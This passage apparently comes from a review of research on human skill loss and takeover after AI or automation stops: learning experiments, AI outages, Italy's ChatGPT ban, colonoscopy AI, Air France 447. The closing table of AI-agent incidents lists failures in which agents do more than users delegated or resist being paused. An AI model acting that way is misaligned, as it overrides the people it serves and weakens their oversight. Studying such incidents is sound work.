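After exclusions, 168 people remained. On the last three problems, those who had used AI solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the controls solved 89% and skipped 1%. Both differences were significant, and the difference in skipping is the best evidence in the three experiments that people give up more readily after AI help.

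However, the AI group's higher skip rate came from a small minority who gave up, while nearly everyone else carried on. The percentages correspond to about 20 skipped problems out of 255 in the AI group, and two or three out of 249 among the controls. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group as a check, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, but the difference between the groups remained significant (p = 0.019).

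### School pupils and programmers

The participants in those experiments had no stake in their answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the answers counted towards school grades. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar ones.

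The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

Pupils with only books scored 28% on the practice problems, those with GPT Base 42%, and those with GPT Tutor 65%. On the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 27%, compared with 32% for those with only books, a relative drop of 17%. The GPT Tutor pupils had scored more than twice as high as the pupils with books in practice, but their exam scores were within half a percentage point of each other. Going by the standard error, any harm from GPT Tutor was probably less than three points.

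Teachers had also given GPT Tutor, but not GPT Base, correct solutions and common mistakes. When asked for an answer, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. To test this, Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. Its errors greatly lowered pupils' practice scores but had no clear effect on their exam scores, apart from weak evidence of harm from arithmetic errors. The researchers conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they had relied on the program to do the practice problems for them.

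The GPT Base pupils did not think they had learned less. This matters if we rely on people to judge their own readiness to take over, because someone who doesn't know they lack a skill has no reason to practise it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 adults who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half the participants had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

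The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

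Here too, people who let the AI do the work scored lowest. The four who only pasted in generated code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are too small to support strong conclusions, and again the programmers had chosen their own approach. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which write code with fewer questions from the user, but they did not test one.

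*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a trial whose quiz asked 55 students to recall a line of the code they had just submitted. This is a little closer to taking over a half-finished program than a quiz about a library is. Of those who had worked alone, 85% recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. In a later quiz, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, even partly, compared with 4% of the others. The ChatGPT users had produced better code (a score of 0.89 against 0.69), but many of them would have had to reread it before they could change it.

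### A trial in which AI users did better

People who lose AI help sometimes do at least as well as people who never had it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored seven percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56%. A week later they were still four points ahead of the others, who scored 50%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

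Some of the immediate advantage may have come from cheating, since students with AI were more likely than those without it to admit breaking the test rules. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the advantage from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody appears to have broken the rules at the second test.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments that gave people AI while they learned and then tested them without it. On average, those who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Many of these experiments used specially designed tutors instead of ordinary chatbots, so the average doesn't contradict the losses in Turkey or among the Trio programmers. But it rules out treating those losses as the normal result of using AI.

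The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. The undergraduates needed facts and explanations, and they most often used AI to explain concepts. People doing fractions mainly need practice, and they lose it when an assistant supplies the answer. The undergraduates also spent as long on the topic with AI as without it, whereas someone who copies an answer can move on at once.

Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments, including the Turkish trial, that randomly assigned learners to groups steered towards different uses of the same AI tool. Steering learners away from having the AI do the work raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. These experiments are better evidence than Liu and colleagues' comparison that the type of use matters, because the learners did not choose their own group.

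These trials mostly measured what people knew, so they don't settle whether AI help makes people give up sooner. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the skipping result.

### What a skipped problem measures

Skipping a question is the closest thing in these trials to refusing to take the task back. Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treat a skip as a deliberate decision not to engage, separate from ability. In practice, unwillingness and inability are hard to tell apart. Someone may click "skip" only after struggling with a fraction for two minutes, and someone who has given up may type a random number, which counts as an answer. In the reading experiment, the researchers caught some of these guesses by counting any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

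Participants also earned the same amount whatever they did, so they could skip problems and finish sooner without losing money, and no one needed the answers. Even so, after losing the assistant, the AI groups attempted 80% of the problems in the first experiment, 90% in the second and 92% in the third. A programmer with a deadline or a nurse with a patient has far stronger reasons to carry on, so we can't infer from the skip rates how often such people would stop.

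Because skipped fractions counted as wrong, some of the gap in solving comes from the AI group skipping more. But the AI group also seems to have done slightly worse on the problems it attempted. In the second experiment, it solved about 79% of them (0.71 ÷ 0.90), while the controls solved about 83% of theirs (0.77 ÷ 0.93). If anything, leaving out the skips understates the difference, since people who skipped a problem would probably have got it wrong.

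Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid 124 people for correctly solving puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. In the middle part of the session, some participants could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object, for a small deduction in points. The last part had no AI, and each solved puzzle earned 18 cents.

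Accuracy in the last part was about the same whether or not people had previously had access to AI (p = 0.91). But those who had been able to get help cheaply spent 112 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had AI. With money at stake, they apparently made up for weaker skills by taking more time. This is only one experiment, and its AI revealed far less than a chatbot that supplies the whole answer. Of the 82 people who had access to it, 33 never asked for help.

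Wu and colleagues also found that predicting unaided performance from performance in the middle part overestimated the people who had used AI and underestimated those who had not. An employer who judges staff by their AI-assisted work would likewise overestimate what they can do alone.

### Lost practice, lower motivation or annoyance

People could do worse after losing an assistant for at least three reasons. They may have missed out on practice that the control group got, become less willing to make an effort, or been annoyed at losing the tool.

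Lost practice has the most support. In the second fraction experiment, the controls had done 11 more problems by hand than the AI group before the test, and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of a practice problem. Controls had worked it out or seen the solution a few minutes earlier, while people in the AI group might only have copied the answer. The instructions also encouraged the controls, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time.

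A lack of practice can also explain why the people who asked for answers did worse on the test than on the easy problems at the start. Liu and colleagues present this as a decline, but two of the three test problems were harder than any at the start. The controls kept up because they had been practising. People who had not practised could fall behind on the harder problems without losing any ability.

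Liu and colleagues emphasise lower motivation as the explanation. They suggest that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels like more effort than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not measure how much effort the work seemed to take or how capable people felt.

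flyingpenguin's blog post *Skinner's AI* argues that the experiments measured a reaction to the withdrawal itself. On this view, people who have just had every request answered will respond badly when the answers stop, whatever their skills. Liu and colleagues cannot exclude this, because they tested people immediately after removing the assistant. In the later experiments the controls also lost a sidebar, but it contained a list of reading tips, which few people would miss. Annoyance is a less convincing explanation for the Turkish results, because every session included an exam without laptops.

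Testing people again the next day would help show whether they skip problems out of annoyance or for lack of practice, because only the annoyance should have faded by then. Researchers could also have the AI group do as many problems by hand as the controls, in addition to the assisted ones. If that group still skipped more problems than the controls, lost practice could not be the reason.

### Why withdrawal is an imperfect stand-in for failure

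As usual with a withdrawal, people in these trials could see that the help was gone, so the results describe only the last steps of a takeover, when a person decides whether to do the work and then does it. Liu and colleagues had also told participants in the instructions that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, although they gave no warning at the moment they removed it.

The AI help also stopped between self-contained problems, so nobody had to take over a half-finished calculation. An AI agent that stops partway through a programming job leaves the user with code they may never have read. Judging by the students who could not recall a line of their own programs, the user could have a lot to catch up on.

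People in Liu and colleagues' experiments also had the assistant for only part of a session of about 15 minutes, which is too short a time to lose an established skill. Evidence on longer use comes mostly from other kinds of research, including a diary study of people who went without their AI tools and observations of doctors performing colonoscopies.

Finally, the trials left people with fewer choices than they would have in an outage. The assistant was not going to return, so there was no point in waiting, and the instructions ruled out other AI tools. Shen and Tamkin found such a rule hard to enforce in their pilot studies. In the first, 35% of people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. Outside an experiment, someone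 who loses one assistant may well open another before trying to do the work by hand.

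## What happens when AI tools in daily use become unavailable

Opening a second assistant during an outage makes sense as long as the second one works. Ookla, which measures the performance of internet services, counted 51 major disruption days across four AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), Claude had major disruptions on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, Gemini on seven, Microsoft Copilot on three and ChatGPT on two.

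The count comes from complaints by American users on Downdetector, Ookla's site for reporting problems. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a day qualifies if a service receives more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. A short failure at a busy hour could be enough, so the count doesn't measure how long people went without the tool. It is also a poor way to rank services, because the threshold depends on how many complaints each one normally gets. Part of the increase may be due to growth in the number of users. If Ookla used a single median for January 2025 to April 2026, a service that had become much more popular would cross the threshold more easily towards the end.

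Regular users of AI tools had good reason to expect interruptions, so the first-failure effect is probably weaker for them than for operators of very reliable automation.

On 3 September 2026, several competing AI services failed within about half an hour of each other, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. ChatGPT's outage began at 10:58 a.m. Eastern time and affected 15 of its components, including login and search, as well as parts of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Anthropic reported elevated errors in several Claude models around the same time. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, went down because of an outage at a computing centre in Memphis. The coding tool Cursor, which runs on models from several companies, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude. Services began to recover after about 50 minutes, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were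 fully back within 4 hours and 40 minutes.

The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Gemini among the failed services, but Google never confirmed a full outage and its problems seem to have been narrower. OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error, but no company explained why so many services had trouble at once. A second subscription would have been little help to someone who switched from Claude to Grok that morning, or from either to Cursor.

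People usually notice when they can't log in to a chatbot. They have a harder time telling how long the problem will last, because a stalled request looks much the same whether the fault is in the application, the cloud provider or the network, so it is hard to decide whether to wait or start doing the work by hand.

Outage statistics don't show which of these people choose, and the social media posts about Claude's outage in February are only anecdotes.

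### Four days without a language model

Oh, Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, asked heavy users of language models to do without them for four consecutive working days (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). They recruited 11 people and excluded one who didn't follow the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others were a junior developer, a DJ, a content creator and a private English teacher. Participants wrote a diary entry when they felt the urge to use a model, and gave an interview afterwards.

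The researchers collected 200 entries. They had asked each person for at least five a day, which adds up to 200, so the total probably reflects the instructions more than how often people missed their tools.

Participants did much of the work themselves, but found it slow. They went back to ordinary search engines and complained about having to think up and revise keywords. Many had underestimated how long tasks would take without a model, and an English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. In a real outage, people who underestimate how long a task takes by hand may start too late.

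Some people took a task back but accepted lower quality. A computer science student who normally had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor decided that the emails didn't need to be perfect. The lower quality matters only if the polish was worth having.

Participants disliked asking other people for help. One worried about looking like a "finger prince" or "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. But two who did ask people found them more helpful than a language model.

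Other work didn't get done. The computer science student put tasks off until the study was over, while a biology student gave up organising information she would usually have given to a model. She also said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted she could. Oh and colleagues may therefore have missed some situations in which people depend most on these tools. They also don't report how often each response occurred.

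Participants also described benefits. They understood their work better when they had to construct the reasoning themselves, and the results felt more like their own. One said of the ideas she came up with unaided, "it really felt like it was mine". Because they had time for fewer tasks, some also thought about which skills mattered in their profession. The computer science student concluded that being able to write code without help did not matter in hers, because she saw herself as a researcher rather than a developer.

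These reports of clarity and ownership are believable, and fit the experiments in which people felt less in control with an artificial partner. However, the daily questionnaire specifically covered positive changes as well as difficulties, and nobody assessed whether the participants' work had improved.

All ten participants believed that using language models had held back their skills. One, a junior developer, called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues put more weight on how people had organised their work around instant help. In their view, someone whose abilities are intact may still struggle without a model because their schedule depends on having one. They can't separate the two explanations because they have no measurements of participants' skills from before they started using the tools.

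Unlike people in a sudden outage, the participants knew when they would lose access to the models and when they would regain it, so they could prepare and could postpone tasks with little risk.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Economists have used real outages as natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes people's circumstances roughly as an experimenter would have. For example, investors don't choose when ChatGPT fails, so if they trade less than usual while it is down, the outage is a plausible cause.

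Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors have the most new information to read.

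*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, a separate analysis by He, divided the trading day into five-minute intervals and found that small private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages and their number of trades by 6.3%. A placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, found nothing significant.

A 6% fall in total trading implies a much larger fall among the people who relied on ChatGPT. It could mean that investors responsible for 6% of trading stopped completely, or that those responsible for 12% cut their trading by half. The figures don't show which of these happened, or how many investors read the company reports themselves and traded as usual.

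This is some of the best available evidence that people do less when an AI tool stops, because the outages were real and the investors had money at stake. But an investor can usually postpone a trade without losing much, and someone who hasn't had time to study a company's accounts may be wise to wait.

Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's outage shutting down the market were unwarranted because large institutions now use several competing tools. That argument is reasonable for isolated failures but less reassuring for a day like 3 September.

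### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A much longer interruption began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned about four weeks later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the ban's effect on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it.

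Their method, known as difference-in-differences, uses the other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy anyway:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

For example, if coding fell by 5% everywhere because Easter was approaching, the subtraction would remove that fall. The method depends on the assumption that Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest.

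Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether each user produced any output in public projects each day, such as adding code or reviewing someone else's. They found no significant change in Italy overall. But among less experienced users, the daily chance of producing something was about 10% higher for the first two working days of the ban, after which the effect shrank. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Experienced users produced about as much as before, but there was weak evidence that they closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests for improvements).

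Less experienced developers apparently did better without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that it had been giving them code with errors they couldn't recognise. They cite a study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have distracted the developers.

If the first explanation is right, the result has more to do with the tool giving wrong output than with it stopping, as in the missile game, where players with a badly aiming agent did worse than players on their own. It would also be a poor guide to losing an AI tool today, because current models write far better code than ChatGPT did in spring 2023. The measure of experience is also crude, because it counts users as less experienced if they opened their GitHub account in 2017 or later, and a veteran programmer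 can open a new account.

An earlier version of the same research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), analysed about 8,000 users and reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban before recovering. That figure referred to software releases (finished versions for others to download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Releases occurred on only about 2.4% of user-days, and the broader measures of output showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper, which has a very different main finding, replaces this version, so the 50% figure should no longer be used as an estimate of the ban's effect.

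Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban until four weeks after it ended. During the ban, Italian users' productivity fell by 6.4% relative to that of French and Portuguese users. Among the quarter with the newest accounts, productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

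Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to capture the effects of the ban, because software development runs in longer cycles. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their own weekly estimates productivity was already down by about 8% in the first week, which includes all four post-ban days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured output differently. Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions, about nine tenths of which were code commits, or saved changes to a project. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure was whether there was any output that day. A programmer who worked on just as many days but saved fewer changes would look less productive in the first study and unchanged in the second. But this doesn't easily explain why beginners improved in the shorter study, and Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results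 when they count activity instead. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and used different cutoffs to separate beginners from experienced users.

The longer study is better evidence about several weeks without the tool, but neither is conclusive about what happened to beginners in the first few days. Both depend on a single country, so anything else that affected Italian programmers in April 2023 could look like an effect of the ban, however many users the researchers include. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for one such problem by repeating their analysis for the week before Good Friday in 2022, and found no comparable pattern.

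Many Italians may never have lost access to the tool. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply in Italy on the first working day of the ban. Use of Tor bridges, another way around blocks, also increased. GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding assistant, remained available throughout. This suggests that one common response to losing an AI tool is to try to get it back or find a replacement before doing its work by hand. Both studies therefore probably understate the effects of a complete loss.

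The evidence that people did less is clearer for financial analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies. This is a good comparison because both groups faced the same company news. Software that detects AI-written text also indicated that the Italian analysts were using AI less, which is direct evidence that the ban had some effect on this group's access.

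### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

A few days or weeks without a tool may reveal how people organise their work, but little about whether months of using it have made them worse at the job. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

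Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to a press release on the science news site Scimex. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%).

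The fall of 6.0 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. These misses matter because removing adenomas prevents cancer.

After the centres introduced AI, they decided at random which examinations would use it. This makes it less likely that doctors saved it for difficult patients. But nobody assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, so the comparison over time could still reflect other changes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists general trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations.

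The mix of patients could matter a great deal. According to figures on HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds of detection 31% lower after the introduction of AI. Differences between patients that they didn't record, or changes at the clinics, could still have affected the result.

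A heavier workload may also have led doctors to find fewer adenomas, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI.

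Many trials have found that AI increases detection, but Science in Poland reports that it did not immediately do so here, which fits this objection. If something at the clinics had made all examinations less thorough, it could have hidden the benefit of AI in the assisted ones and lowered detection in the rest. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less attentive both with and without AI, with the software making up for it when it was on. A control group of clinics that never introduced AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

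Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors had not necessarily lost skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth and so searched the screen less actively. Three months is long enough to change a habit, but a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of examinations. Recovering a lost skill takes practice, whereas a reminder to search carefully might restore a habit, as a run of faults partly did in the gauge-monitoring experiment.

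The 2026 review found no other direct study of whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues studied this question in a trial planned in advance that included doctors with different levels of experience (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

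Beginners may respond differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) retrospectively studied six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality. Six people are too few to establish much, but a beginner who learns from the software's marks is in a different position from an expert who stops looking for what it will mark anyway.

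Like participants in other studies of withdrawal, the Polish doctors knew beforehand whether they would have the software. A doctor whose screen stopped showing marks might not notice that the software had failed, because a screen without marks can also mean a healthy bowel.

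## Accident and incident reports

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 noticed immediately that their autopilot had stopped, and one of them took the controls, which nobody had done on Eastern Flight 401. But he misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and flew it into a stall. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot stopped, killing all 228 people on board.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on the crash in July 2012. It is more useful than most accident reports for judging how people take over from automation, because the investigators also looked at what other crews had done after losing their airspeed readings.

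### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. After three and a half hours the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge while the autopilot flew the aircraft at 35,000 feet. About ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that did not protect against a stall.

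A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The table gives the time since the autopilot disconnected, in minutes and seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The co-pilot in the right-hand seat says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
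| 0:31 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again |
| 0:44 | The nose is back to about 6 degrees above level and the aircraft has stopped rolling from side to side |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the co-pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose again |
| 1:32 | The other co-pilot takes control, but the first takes it back almost at once |
| 1:37 | The captain returns; within seconds the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
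| 4:23 | The recording ends |

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in nearly level flight. The BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds and found that if the co-pilot had done nothing, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to one side but stayed close to its altitude. Instead, it climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose and had the aircraft roughly under control when the stall warning began.

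The warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew had some reason to doubt it. A 2004 Airbus bulletin had listed false stall warnings among the possible symptoms of wrong speed or altitude readings. The BEA also cites research showing that busy people can fail to take in an alarm, especially a rare one that conflicts with what they see. The guidance bars on the displays may have made things worse, because for most of those 54 seconds they were in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody knows whether the co-pilot followed them.

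Later the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled by then. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause a new problem.

Within 11 seconds, the crew of Air France 447 had noticed that the automation had stopped, decided to act and identified the loss of airspeed readings. An experimenter who timed only the first touch of the controls would have rated this takeover as excellent. But the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing and did not fly it competently. The BEA's list of causes, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" as well as the faulty readings.

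### Crews who kept control

The BEA studied 13 other A330 and A340 flights that lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them. Every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits and was later able to use the autopilot again. Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents. Five crews descended on purpose after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. One of the 13 flights had no valid speed reading for 3 minutes and 20 seconds, while the left-hand display on Flight 447 was wrong for only 29 seconds.

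These 13 crews all succeeded, mostly by keeping the nose where it was or descending a little. Four failed to recognise that their airspeed readings were unreliable, and the BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the official procedure, although pilots are supposed to know its first steps by heart. A person can evidently manage a takeover with a poor understanding of the fault if doing very little is safe, as it usually is in level cruise.

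Accident reports alone are not enough to calculate how often pilots lose control when the autopilot disconnects at high altitude, because they leave out the successful takeovers. A crash always leads to an investigation, but a successful takeover may leave only a crew's report to its airline. Someone who read only accident reports might therefore conclude that pilots tend to lose control in this situation.

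The 13 flights don't give the true rate either. The BEA could study only flights for which it had data, which excluded several known cases. The sample is also small. Even if one crew in five lost control, there would be about a 5% chance that 13 crews in a row kept it (0.8 to the power of 13 is 0.055). So most crews probably cope, but 13 flights are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in ten from one in a thousand.

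The other flights also help guard against hindsight, because it is easy to say that pilots should have recognised a stall once you know it happened. The BEA asked whether a different crew would have responded in the same way. Statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13, suggest that others would have shared much of the confusion. The crews in these events found the situation hard to analyse and rarely called for the airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning did not fit the rest of what they saw.

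The Flight 447 crew differed from the 13 others mainly in how long they kept raising the nose, and even this had some precedent. On an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. They then responded to the stall warnings by pushing the stick forward hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA did not count this flight among the 13 because it had no crew report.

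### Which flying skills fade

Gaps in training explain the mistakes of the co-pilot at the controls at least as well as a lack of recent practice in flying by hand, because he could not have forgotten skills he never learned. He had 2,936 hours of flying experience and had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator four months earlier. However, that exercise took place at low altitude, and Air France pilots told the BEA that it involved little or no surprise. The airline taught stalls when pilots first qualified on the smaller A320, also at low altitude, and did not return to them in later training.

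In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what experienced pilots can still do by hand. Sixteen airline pilots, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. All of them had trained to fly without automatic guidance, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes.

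The pilots still controlled the aircraft well when they flew by hand without guidance. While descending towards the airport with the autopilot on, they strayed more than ten knots from 8% of their assigned speeds and more than 300 feet from 2% of their assigned altitudes. By hand, they strayed that far from 15% of speeds and 10% of altitudes. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only 48 assignments of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline.

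The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Four of the 16 did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors. Nearly all of them could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

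The experimenters also gave the pilots a fault like the one on Flight 447 by making every airspeed display wrong. All 16 remarked on the problem and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 also let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to trigger the warning. Half of the pilots had at most 2 warnings, and the rest had 4 to 13. Unlike the co-pilot on Flight 447, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, although only 5 added thrust.

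A full crew would probably have done better, because the experimenters had told the second pilot in the simulator not to point out problems or suggest solutions. They had also secretly disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures. On the other hand, the pilots knew they were taking part in an experiment, and no one's life depended on the result.

Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had always flown by hand, so their results do not directly show that skills declined. They describe a 1971 experiment that provides better evidence of decline, because the researchers trained pilots to a set standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but become significantly worse at tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

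Bainbridge expected operators to lose both physical skill and knowledge. These experiments suggest that people lose the thinking skills a job requires more easily than the physical ones, at least if they once learned the physical ones thoroughly. Thinking skills were also what the Flight 447 crew most lacked. If thinking skills are easier to lose, hand-flying practice alone would not prepare pilots well for a takeover that begins with a confusing fault.

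The pilots' attention may matter as well as their practice. They reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, but 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing keep their skills. A correlation among 16 pilots is weak support for this, and pilots who find navigation dull may both daydream more and make more mistakes.

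### What the incident databases contain

Most failures of AI agents are never investigated the way the BEA would investigate them. The public record is mostly news stories, which volunteers and researchers collect in databases.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two of these databases, which together held 3,754 records. They looked for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After they removed duplicates and cases that did not involve a failure between people and a working agent, 695 incidents remained. Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of them, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than 16 rounds.

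This produced 12 types of failure. The researchers classed an incident as high-autonomy if the agent led the work and the person only delegated, approved or observed. An incident can appear in more than one row.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High-autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
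| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | People can't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
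| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has consequences | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure but have no real chance to prevent its effect | 60 | 54 |
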